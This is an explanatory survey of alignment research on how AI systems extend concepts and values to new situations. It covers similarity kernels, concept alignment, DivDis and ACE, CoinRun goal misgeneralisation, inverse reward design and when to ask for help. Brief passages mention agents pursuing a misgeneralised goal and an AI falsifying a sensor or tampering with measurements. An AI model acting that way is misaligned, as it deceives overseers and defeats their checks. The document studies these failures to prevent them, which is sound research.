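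The experiment used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or asking a police officer for directions. One group of 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty and popularity. Twenty language models provided similarity scores for the same pairs.

A simple learning program then used one model's similarities as its kernel. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose an action from a random selection and received the human rating of that action, with some noise, as a reward. This phase used only 25 of the actions. The program then had to choose among the other 25 without further learning. The table shows how strongly the average reward on these new actions correlated with how human-like the model's similarities were. The three columns differ in which pairs of actions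 were used to measure human-likeness.

| Scale | All pairs | Pairs of familiar actions | Familiar with new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
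| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten scales, models with more human-like similarities did better, and the similarities between old and new actions mattered most, as the theory predicts. Difficulty was the exception. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because how hard people find an action depends on their own abilities.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's tiny p-values suggest. With only 20 models, some of the correlations are too small to reach those p-values unless the analysis counted hundreds of separate runs. None of the models was very human-like, and even the best had a correlation of only 0.40 with people's similarity ratings. A further test by Wynn and colleagues is more convincing. They gradually moved each model's similarities towards the human ones, and every model's performance improved, which other differences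 between the models can't explain.

Wynn and colleagues also ran a control task in which the reward was the number of characters in an action's description. As expected, a kernel based on length earned a higher average reward than the human kernel while the program was learning (80.4 against 70.2). The human kernel was slightly ahead on new actions (48.3 against 44.3), but the researchers found that the length kernel's result depended heavily on which actions were new, and that it usually did about as well as the human kernel or better. For morality, the human kernel earned 71.3 on new actions and the length kernel 51.6.

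In simulations with artificial scores, a sufficiently wrong kernel did worse than a method that learned about each action separately. A learner without a useful notion of similarity may do better by treating every case as unrelated.

This task is too easy for chatbots. When nine language models chose the actions directly, most averaged less than one immoral choice per run, and the correlation between human-likeness and reward was 0.1. Developers had already trained these models extensively on human preferences, so there was little left for the borrowed similarities to improve.

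### Whether concepts have to come before values

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. They give the example of an adult and a young child who both want to share some juice fairly. If the child thinks that a tall, thin glass contains more juice than a short, wide one holding the same amount, the two will disagree about what is fair.

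The paper also argues that using the same words isn't enough to ensure the same meaning, citing an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit in the grass. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and all three fit whatever the linguist observes. The paper suggests connecting words to images and other experience, and letting people and machines adjust to each other in conversation. This would rule out many mistaken meanings, but any picture of a rabbit would still fit all three of Quine's.

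Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, put part of the argument into mathematics. Suppose we see somebody standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes that everyone understands the street may conclude that this person wants a bicycle to hit them. A better observer considers that the person might not know about the lane. Given a path ζ, this observer infers the person's reward function, R, together with their simplified picture of how the world works, T̃:

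P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fixes T̃ at the truth and infers only R. The paper limits how much this can cost:

difference in performance ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · d

R_max is the largest reward for a single step, γ is the discount factor, and d is the largest mismatch between the person's picture and the truth. If R_max is 1, γ is 0.9 and d is 0.1, the limit on lost reward is 9, while a perfect agent could collect at most 10. A small misunderstanding could therefore ruin an agent's performance, although we can't tell from an upper limit how often this happens.

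Rane and colleagues simulated people walking through small mazes towards a pink or a yellow goal. Some walls had lighter squares, or notches, that people could walk through if they noticed them. In the hardest case, a walker preferred pink but hadn't noticed the notches. She reached pink in the one maze where she didn't need them and settled for yellow in the other two. The ordinary method inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow, while the method that also inferred how she pictured the maze correctly identified pink.

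They then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70 per cent correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink, and at least 98 per cent were right in each of the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the better method's and 0.76 with the ordinary one's, but each correlation comes from only four cases.

The participants also had a good deal of help, because they learned from the instructions that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their favourite colour if they thought they could reach it. The better method had the same two possibilities built in. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an observer needs the right misunderstanding among its candidate explanations, but it doesn't show how to find that one on an ordinary street, where countless misunderstandings are possible. The better method also inferred the walker's concepts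 and values together, although the paper's title suggests that it settled the concepts first.

### Training networks on human similarity

Developers can change which things a network treats as similar. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which later appeared in *Nature*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained image networks on human judgements. They started from a data set in which people saw three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. If someone shown two dogs and a fish picks the fish, for example, that implies they see the dogs as more alike.

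Such judgements are expensive to collect, so the researchers used a "teacher" network to produce more. They adjusted its representations with a linear transformation, x′ = Wx + b, until its choices matched people's, including how much people disagreed. They then used the teacher to judge new sets of three images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained other networks to reproduce those judgements. A penalty kept these networks' weights close to their original values, to preserve the finer distinctions they had already learned.

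This precaution matters because some earlier transformations brought networks closer to human judgements but made them worse at other tasks, as *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes.

Before this training, networks were already good at recognising the limits of ordinary categories but poor at broader groupings. For example, one network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruit because of their texture, colour or background. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the networks agreed with the majority of people only 36 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Training raised agreement to between 66 and 69 per cent. A typical person agreed with the majority of the others 62 per cent of the time.

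Teaching the networks which things people consider alike also improved ordinary classification, where they had to extend labels that had nothing to do with the original judgements. When the researchers gave four networks one labelled example of each category in ten data sets, accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 combinations of network and data set. All the networks also did better when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of the same categories. On a set of photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

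Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that their method learns a single notion of similarity for every purpose, though people judge similarity differently depending on the context. Human judgements also vary between people and cultures, and they contain mistakes that a developer may not want to copy.

### Candidate meanings written as sentences

Language can also supply a prior that reflects what people know. Phrases like "numbers ending in 6" or "art supplies" name groupings that people find useful, and hardly anyone writes about powers of two except 32. A language model trained on human writing should therefore be more likely to produce sensible meanings than strange ones.

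Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, used this for the number game. A language model reads the examples and writes up to 100 possible rules in English. A second step translates each rule into a short computer program, which lists the numbers from 1 to 100 that fit. The likelihood of an example X under a rule C is

p(X | C) = (1 − ε) / |C| + ε / 100 if X fits the rule, and ε / 100 otherwise.

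This is the size principle with a small allowance, ε, for exceptions, so one counterexample leaves a rule with a little weight rather than none.

Ellis tried two priors over the sentences. The first was simply the probability that a language model gave to each sentence. For the second, he described each sentence by 384 numbers, φ(C), taken from a network that represents what sentences mean, and set

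p(C) ∝ exp(θ · φ(C))

He then adjusted the weights θ until the whole model's predictions matched people's answers as closely as possible. This doesn't require anyone to explain their reasoning, because the training data consist only of examples and the proportion of people who accepted each new number.

The model predicted the answers of Tenenbaum's eight participants fairly well with the untuned prior, after evaluating 50 to 100 rules, and very closely with the tuned prior. Writing the rules as computer code instead of English made the predictions considerably worse. So did proposing rules without using the examples, because there are too many possible rules to find good ones by chance.

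A second test used 112 logical concepts, such as "the largest blue object", and answers from 1,596 people. They saw groups of coloured shapes, guessed which ones belonged to a concept and then learned the correct answer. The tuned model accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in their answers, and its accuracy was within 3 percentage points of theirs. A Bayesian program that built rules from a fixed set of logical parts predicted people's answers slightly less well, even after about a billion attempts to find rules.

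Tuning the prior was essential in this test, whereas Lake and colleagues found that refitting the prior weights barely helped in the number game. The two results are compatible because Lake and colleagues' original weights already reflected a researcher's judgement of which rules were natural, while Ellis's untuned prior measured how probable a sentence's wording was. People can express a complicated logical rule in many ways, and an awkward sentence may describe a natural concept.

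English also let the model express a wider range of concepts. Ellis invented two concepts, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour", and tested them on 16 people. The model learned the first after two groups of shapes and the second after four, while people needed three for the second. The program with fixed logical parts couldn't express either concept.

The model can still consider only the rules that the language model proposes. Ellis also limited the test to concepts that a program can check exactly, and nobody can translate "avoid harm" into a few lines of code. He suggests that another network could decide whether a case fits a sentence, but then the model's extrapolation would depend partly on how that network applies the word "harm". In imitative generalisation, people make this decision instead, to avoid that dependence.

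### Letting the purpose decide what is similar

A learner can also use a written meaning to decide which similarities to use. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) imagine a person who shows a robot how to pack a bag for an art class, starting with a paintbrush. Next time there is no paintbrush, only modelling clay, a toothbrush and a kitchen scrubber. The scrubber looks most like a paintbrush, and the toothbrush has the most similar name. The clay resembles a paintbrush only because both are art supplies.

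In this method, the robot first learns a reward function from demonstrations in the usual way. A language model, GPT-4o, then compares the demonstrations with paths that the person didn't prefer and writes the likely intent, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, the language model uses this intent to match each one with an object from training or mark it as irrelevant. For example, the robot evaluates a plan involving clay as if the clay were a paintbrush, so it can use its old reward function without retraining. If the intent were "set aside painting supplies", the clay would be irrelevant.

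Amin and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a simulated robot arm and more than 50 unfamiliar objects. The method had to predict which of two possible movements the person would prefer. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by their descriptions, or by asking the same language model without giving it an intent. The method beat the next best alternative by about 20 per cent when packing a bag or filling a drawer, and by about 7 per cent when carrying a mug or sweeping up a spill. Tests on a physical arm gave similar results for two of the tasks.

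The researchers supplied part of the prior by telling the language model to refer to categories instead of particular objects, so it would write "avoid sharp objects near fruit" and not "avoid scalpels near peaches". This is sensible for these tasks, but the demonstrations alone didn't establish how far the person's wishes extended. For example, a paintbrush and a sketchbook are both art supplies, but they are also both things that fit in a bag. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may choose the wrong level of generality, and their robot doesn't yet ask when it is unsure.

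The paper also limits the error that the matching can introduce. Let K(s, s′) be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between a new situation and its match, and let L be the most that the learned reward can change as similarity falls from 1 to 0. The total error along a path is then at most

L · Σ (1 − K)

If L is 2 and each of 20 steps has a similarity of 0.95, the limit is 2 × 20 × 0.05, or 2.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the error is only the difference from what the learned reward function would have given the new situation directly. Amin and colleagues developed their method because that function may give unfamiliar objects arbitrary values. The formula doesn't limit the difference from the reward the user has in mind, which is what matters to the user. In the paper's experiments, K was always 0 or 1. If the language model wrongly matched a toothbrush with a paintbrush, K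 would be 1 and the formula would put the error at zero.

### Whether different learners find the same concepts

Matching concepts to people's would take less work if capable learners tended to arrive at the same ones anyway. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two alignment researchers, have tried to identify when we can count on this. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they consider two agents that make the same predictions about some part of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions with respect to two parts of what the agents observe:

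- **Mediation.** Once we know the latent, one part gives us no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out the latent from either part alone.

The bias of a coin comes close to meeting both conditions. If we flip the coin 10,000 times and divide the results in half, we can estimate the bias from either half to within a percentage point or two. Once we know the bias, we learn nothing more about the second half from the first.

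Suppose one agent uses a natural latent, Λ, and another uses a variable, M, that explains every connection between the two parts, so that the parts are independent given M. Each part alone determines Λ, a condition called redundancy, so the two parts always give the same value of Λ. Parts that are independent given M can always agree only if M determines Λ. This result requires redundancy because the second agent could use either part as M, and that part alone would then have to determine Λ.

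If "tree" or "temperature" refers to a natural latent, people and machines should be able to translate the concept between their different theories. Scientists should also be able to translate it from an old theory to a new one that explains the same observations, which would help with the changes of ontology that worry Armstrong.

These conditions are hard for everyday concepts to meet. A husky's head and tail each indicate its breed, so "husky" has considerable redundancy. But huskies with larger heads also tend to have larger tails, so knowing the breed doesn't make head and tail independent. The natural latent, if there is one, would also have to include size and perhaps age.

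A more serious problem is that the guarantee applies only where the two agents' predictions agree and the conditions hold. Concept extrapolation often begins when the conditions stop holding, as happened with "death" once surgeons could restart hearts. The theorem doesn't determine which part of the old concept to keep, or ensure that an agent will pursue the concept people meant. *Natural Latents* acknowledges that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

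Experiments with image networks give little reason to rely on convergence. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained for different purposes had quite different representations, and that these became much more alike only after training on human-like similarities. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six image models and found no correlation between their scores on standard tests and how easily people could interpret them, though with so few models it could have missed a moderate one. The more interpretable models matched people's broad similarity judgements better.

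*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested whether four networks that resist small, deliberate changes to an image categorize images as people do. It used 1,008 images, each designed to make two networks confidently choose different categories. Sixty people largely agreed with one another about the images, but none of the networks agreed with them more often than chance. The design exaggerates this failure, because whenever one network in a pair agreed with people, the other had to be wrong, so the four could not all have done well. Even so, none of the networks stood out from the rest, as one that shared people's categories would have.

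Even a network that matches people on moderately unusual cases may not match them on stranger ones. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) ranked distorted images by how much the distortion reduced people's accuracy. On mild distortions, vision transformers made more human-like errors than convolutional networks, an older type of network. On severe distortions, the convolutional networks made the more human-like errors. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistent.

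## Acting while several meanings remain possible

A network can agree with people about thousands of pictures and still have learned a rule that gives the wrong answer on the next strange one. Ordinary training doesn't reveal this, because it keeps only one of the rules that fit equally well. A system that kept several candidate meanings could compare them on each new case. It could go ahead if they agreed, and otherwise ask somebody or look for an action that was acceptable under all of them.

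### Which features come apart

No system can keep every meaning that fits its examples, because there are far too many. Armstrong explained on the AXRP podcast how unlabelled pictures can shorten the list. In his example, each labelled picture shows two matching handwritten digits, one above the other, so any fragment of either digit is enough to predict the label. Suppose the system then receives unlabelled pictures, many with a zero above a one or a one above a zero. In these pictures, the fragments of each digit still go together, but the top digit no longer matches the bottom one. The system now needs only two candidate meanings, "top digit" and "bottom digit". If the new pictures had joined the left half of a zero to the right half of a one, it would have needed different candidates.

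The unlabelled pictures show which differences between meanings matter in the new setting, but not which digit the label refers to. This leaves a person with a much smaller question to answer.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a training method based on a similar idea. One motivating example is chest X-rays. Many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain and then miss the condition in untreated patients.

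DivDis uses labelled cases together with unlabelled cases from the setting where people will use the classifier. A single network processes each picture and passes the result to two or more "heads", which each give their own answer. With two heads, training minimises

(error on labelled pictures) + λ₁ · I + λ₂ · D

The first term makes both heads fit the labels. I is the mutual information between the heads, which measures how well one head's answers on the unlabelled pictures predict the other's. Reducing it pushes the heads towards different features. D penalises a head whose overall mix of answers is far from what the developer expects. Without it, a head could become independent of the other by giving every unlabelled picture the same label. The two λs set the weight of each penalty.

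Simply rewarding the heads for disagreeing would not ensure that they use different features, because one head could give the opposite of the other's answer on every unlabelled picture while relying on the same feature.

A person then chooses a head by labelling a few of the pictures on which the heads differ most. Sometimes one label was enough. The person can also check which part of a picture each head relies on. In one test, each training picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. One head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, so someone who knew whether the labels described the digit or the vehicle could have chosen a head without labelling any more pictures.

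DivDis was tested on photographs of birds, using a labelled set that contained only water birds on water and land birds on land. Classifiers were scored by their accuracy on the combination of bird and background they handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for two networks trained independently. Choosing the better of the two independent networks raised their score only to 36.0 per cent, which suggests that both had learned nearly the same rule. In tests of this kind, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting also did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128 labels.

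### How often the meanings disagree

DivDis works best when the two features are independent in the unlabelled pictures. If half of the new bird photographs break the old pattern, a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier have a mutual information of zero. If only 10 per cent break it, the two classifiers agree on 90 per cent of the photographs and have a mutual information of 0.53 bits. The training penalty then pushes the heads away from the correct pair.

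In 2022, Aligned AI, a company where Armstrong worked, designed a test around this difficulty. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled set, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD". The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of word and expression, and the mix rate is the share of pictures in which the two conflict. A program has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word.

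Aligned AI reported 92.5 per cent accuracy at a mix rate of 10 per cent, and an average of 90.3 per cent over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a program that used the word for both classifiers would score 75 per cent by getting every word and half of the expressions right.

A reader objected that the task amounted to sorting pictures into groups. A program could divide the unlabelled pictures into four clusters, find the two that match the labelled pictures, and try both ways of assigning labels to the other two. The objection is fair. The program's designer knows that exactly two features, which always occur together in the labelled pictures, will vary independently in the unlabelled ones. Nobody would have that knowledge about "harm".

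The post places Aligned AI's program between a full Bayesian learner and an ordinary classifier. The Bayesian learner would already have both "expression" and "word" in its prior before it saw a conflicting picture, while the classifier would never consider the second meaning. Aligned AI's program generates the second meaning only when the unlabelled pictures make it relevant.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues later published a method of this kind, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). The user sets a minimum mix rate. With 1,000 unlabelled photographs and a minimum of 10 per cent, ACE looks for the 50 most likely to get a "yes" from the first head and a "no" from the second, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. For example, if the first head gives "husky" a probability of 0.7 and the second gives it 0.4,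 the chance of "yes, no" is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. If this is among the 50 highest, training pushes the first head towards "yes" and the second towards "no". ACE doesn't push the heads to disagree about the remaining 900.

Training for confident answers also tends to move each head's boundary into regions with few photographs. This helps if human concepts also have their boundaries there. Daniels and colleagues assume they do, citing Wentworth and others.

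They compared ACE with DivDis and with D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* that trains models to agree on the labelled data and disagree on unfamiliar data. They used six sets of pictures or text, with mix rates from 10 to 100 per cent. DivDis did its best at a mix rate of 50 per cent and D-BAT at 100. ACE with a minimum of 10 per cent beat every other method at a mix rate of 10 per cent, but became less accurate as the rate rose. With a minimum of 50 per cent, it beat the others at mix rates of 50 per cent and above, but did poorly at lower rates.

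The minimum is a prior belief about how often the meanings differ, so setting it wrongly hurts performance. Daniels and colleagues report that developers can estimate the mix rate without labels from the new setting. However, they scored the methods by using the true answers to match each head to a concept. The scores therefore show whether a good head was available, but someone would still have to choose it. ACE also performed competitively on a benchmark for detecting tampered measurements, a problem much like the falsified carbon dioxide readings.

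An independent study, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), found that DivDis and D-BAT were highly sensitive to the unlabelled data, and that adding more heads did not solve the problem. It also found that using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The network's inductive bias therefore still affects which alternatives it finds.

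Another obstacle is the computation needed to produce alternatives, as Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. *DIVERSE*, a method from 2026, avoids retraining by adding small adjustable layers to a trained network and searching their settings for versions that are about as accurate but make different predictions. It found such versions for pictures of digits, chest X-rays and everyday objects. This reduces the computation needed, but a person wouldn't necessarily recognise the different rules these versions follow.

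### Finding the coin

When the alternatives are recognisable, a person can choose between them quickly. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old story, probably untrue, about a military tank detector that had learned to recognise the weather. They trained a classifier on tanks in bright light and empty forests in dim light, and it learned to rely on brightness. Their program then used unlabelled pictures to find a second classifier. A person could tell which classifier recognised tanks by looking at the two pictures on which they disagreed most. A reader who asked for technical details was told that a paper would follow.

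In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to the game in which agents learn to run right instead of getting the coin. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 new levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and saved pictures from its first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these pictures with rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.

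A person could then look at one high-scoring picture for each candidate and choose the coin. After that, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" agent that maximised the average of the two candidates without help from a person. They tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
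|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Coin reward, after a person's choice | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent got the coin in most levels only because it ran into it on the way. The agent with the coin reward, by contrast, turned back in one level for a coin that the ordinary agent had passed. This is good evidence that it had learned a better goal, but the claim in the paper's subtitle to have solved goal misgeneralisation is too strong. The agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. The paper also gives no score for an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so we can't tell how many of these failures came from a wrong goal rather than a lack of skill.

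More varied training can teach a CoinRun agent the intended goal without the agent having to track several possible meanings. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment of Langosco and colleagues and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to get them wherever they were.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a more systematic version, which trains an agent to minimise its largest regret across levels. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. Their mouse that always runs to one corner has very little regret on average, but it has a whole point of regret in the one maze where the cheese is elsewhere. Minimising the largest regret would rule out this behaviour, however rare that maze was. This requires levels where the two goals differ and a reward that is reliable in those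 levels, whereas Aligned AI's agent needed the levels but not the reward.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

A reward is least reliable in cases its designer didn't consider. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests the robot on dirt and grass and writes a reward for those, but never thinks of lava. Her reward therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that took the reward literally might drive into it.

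Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would have the robot treat Alice's formula as evidence about what she wants. They assume that designers tend to choose formulas that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. The probability that the true reward has weights w, given the stated weights w̃, is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior. The list φ̃ gives the average amount of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows the stated reward in the test environment, and w·φ̃ is the true value of that behaviour. A larger β means more trust in the designer. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the formulas Alice could have written.

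Alice's test environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero for every formula she could have written. The weight on lava therefore does not affect the exponential or Z(w). If the lava weight is independent of the other terrain weights under the prior, its posterior is the same as its prior.

Suppose the prior gives equal probability to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. One route to the target takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, and another takes 8 steps and avoids it. Each step costs 1. A robot that maximises average reward will use the average lava weight, 0, and cross the lava for an average score of −4 instead of −8, just as it would if it were certain the weight was 0.

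The robot in the paper samples possible rewards from the posterior and chooses the route with the best worst case. The lava route's worst case is −14, so the robot goes around the lava. If the prior had allowed only weights of −1, 0 and +1, that worst case would have been −5, and the same robot would have driven through the lava.

In simulations, this planning kept robots out of lava much more reliably than following the stated reward. It also helped when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that knew only the three familiar terrains. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled a robot that followed the stated reward. The cautious robot also had to infer the possible rewards from behaviour on terrain that the classifier had already sorted, which made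 it harder to find the right uncertainty about them. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during testing. One sensor then registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass, and the cautious robot went to a target on which both agreed.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point, and the choice of reference point can change which action the robot takes. Suppose the first of two actions scores 5 under one possible reward and 1 under another, while the second action scores 3 and 2. The first action's worst score is 1 and the second's is 2, so the robot chooses the second. If we measure each reward relative to the first action, that action scores 0 under both, while the second scores −2 and +1. The second action's worst score is now −2, so the robot chooses the first, although the ranking of the actions under each reward is the same as before. Hadfield-Menell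 and colleagues got their best results by using typical behaviour in the test environment as the reference, which makes the robot prefer what it did there.

They acknowledge that such a robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava if both were new to it. They also don't expect the method to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. Later work let the robot ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still needs a prior over the true rewards, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines the questions with cautious planning.

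### When to ask

Questions take people's time, so a system needs a rule for when to ask them. Suppose an action gains 1 under one meaning of an instruction and loses 100 under another, which has probability p. Asking costs 0.1 and always gets a correct answer, after which the system acts only if the action is good. The average results are

acting: (1 − p) − 100p
asking: (1 − p) − 0.1

Acting is better only if 100p is less than 0.1, which means that p is below 0.001.

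| True probability of the bad meaning | Average result of acting | Average result of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | −4.05 | 0.85 |

Suppose the system's prior puts p at 0.0005 when the right figure is 0.05. The system follows the rule correctly, but because its prior is wrong, it never asks and loses 4.05 per decision on average. Asking would have gained 0.85, so the error leaves it 4.90 worse off. The opposite error does much less harm. A system whose prior puts p at 0.05 when the right figure is 0.0005 asks needlessly every time, which leaves it 0.05 per decision worse off than acting without asking.

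This suggests asking more often than the prior alone would justify when asking loses little. If the system faced 10,000 such decisions and asked about 100 of them at random, the questions would lose 10 in total. If the true probability were 0.05, they would have a 99.4 per cent chance of finding at least one bad case, while acting on all 10,000 without asking would lose about 40,500. But random questions help only if the later decisions resemble the ones the system asked about.

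One answer can also settle many cases. The happy-faces post points out that when a person labels a conflicting picture, the program learns which rule to follow as well as what that picture shows. If the same ambiguity affected 1,000 decisions and the system never detected its losses, acting without asking would be worthwhile only if p were below one in a million.

A system can't ask about a difference that it doesn't represent. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help, which consistently improved their performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent tended to ask only after it had made a mistake. Trinh and colleagues found signs that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all, in which case a level with the coin in the wrong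 place would have looked normal to the agent.

### Combining the meanings

If nobody is available to answer, the system can look for an action that does reasonably well under every meaning. The prudent CoinRun agent did this by averaging. This worked because an agent can often both get the coin and reach the right end in the same level.

Averaging can still favor an option that scores very low under one meaning because it scores high under another. On AXRP, Armstrong suggested adding the logarithms of the scores instead. A rise from 1 to 10 then counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100, so the system gains more from each point added to a low score. Suppose one option scores 100 under the first meaning and 1 under the second, while another scores 40 under both. The first option has the higher average (50.5 versus 40), but the second has the higher sum of natural logarithms (7.4 versus 4.6),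 so the system chooses the second.

Armstrong thinks many human values allow such compromises because they have diminishing returns. Nobody knows exactly how to balance liberty against the absence of pain, but he expects a wide range of balances to produce very good worlds. Even a strange goal such as making paperclips can be combined with human flourishing, since a world can have more of both.

Adding the logarithms works poorly, however, when two meanings are exact opposites. Suppose Filan's bank balance, x, can be anything from 0 to 100, and one meaning scores it as x while the other scores it as 100 − x. If the system gives the meanings equal weight, it will keep the balance at 50, which is a poor result whichever meaning is correct.

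Using logarithms also gives a very unlikely reversal some influence. If the reversed meaning has a weight of 0.01, a system that maximises the weighted average ignores it and keeps the balance at 100. A system that maximises the weighted average of the logarithms keeps it at 99. The difference hardly matters for a bank balance, but if the reversed meaning counted suffering as good, the system would deliberately preserve 1 per cent of the maximum possible suffering.

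The result also depends on where each scale starts. Adding 100 to every score under the reversed meaning doesn't change how the balances rank under that meaning, but with equal weights it moves the chosen balance from 50 to 100. Armstrong called conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method" and agreed that it doesn't really work for strictly opposed values. To use it safely, a system would first need a prior that excludes the reversed meanings or gives them almost no weight.

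### Naive, guided and explicit generalisation

In 2026 Armstrong distinguished three ways a system can extend concepts. In naive generalisation, the system applies its existing categories to new cases without checking whether they still fit, as an ordinary image classifier does. In guided generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it. In explicit generalisation, the system has its own method for extending concepts and doesn't depend on correction, although human oversight still helps.

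By this standard, the CoinRun agent that had human help shows guided generalisation, because a person chose the goal. According to the 2023 paper, later agents would make this choice themselves. In the 2025 paper on ACE, a person still uses a few labels to select a classifier, or uses the disagreements between classifiers to measure uncertainty.

Armstrong doubts that guidance will be enough. People supply the judgements that the system failed to reach, and he sees no reason to expect that more examples of such judgements will suddenly teach it to make them. He proposes to build explicit generalisation in three stages:

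1. The system recognises when a situation is new in a way that matters for its values, and stops.
2. It works out which concepts and values apply, so that it can ask a useful question and give the person enough context to answer it.
3. It extends the values itself, with less and less help.

The first stage is harder than detecting novelty. Each time the Bitcoin blockchain grows, its length is one that no AI has met before, and an assistant that stopped every time would be useless. But it should stop when it discovers that it can falsify a sensor. To tell these cases apart, it already needs some idea of what people care about. A system with a poor prior could miss a dangerous change, just as the overconfident system in the calculation never asked its question.

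Little of this programme is public. The papers on DivDis and ACE explain how to separate features in pictures and text, and Lee and colleagues have released their code. The CoinRun paper reports scores but calls its algorithm proprietary, and its results come from the company that developed the method. Armstrong wrote in 2026 that early results on the three stages were promising and that, to his knowledge, no other approach had matched some of his results on goal misgeneralisation. His posts gave no scores for the new work, and he told a reader that he wouldn't share all the details. One reason he gives for keeping the research private is that he expects methods that extend values to make AI more capable in general.

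## What would make one extrapolation correct

A score for a method that extends concepts means little until somebody decides what counts as a right answer. This is easy for dog breeds, because a breeder can label the husky on grass. With harm or fairness, people could judge an extrapolation by whether it helps predict the world, matches what they say about the new case, matches what they would say after reflection, or has acceptable results under every meaning that still fits. A prior can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

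### A concept that split and a concept that people built

The everyday concept of temperature has split into two, the quantity physicists measure and how warm something feels. A metal bench and a wooden bench left overnight in the same cold room have the same physical temperature in the morning, but the metal one feels colder. Each concept keeps part of what people used to mean by "cold", and neither is a mistake.

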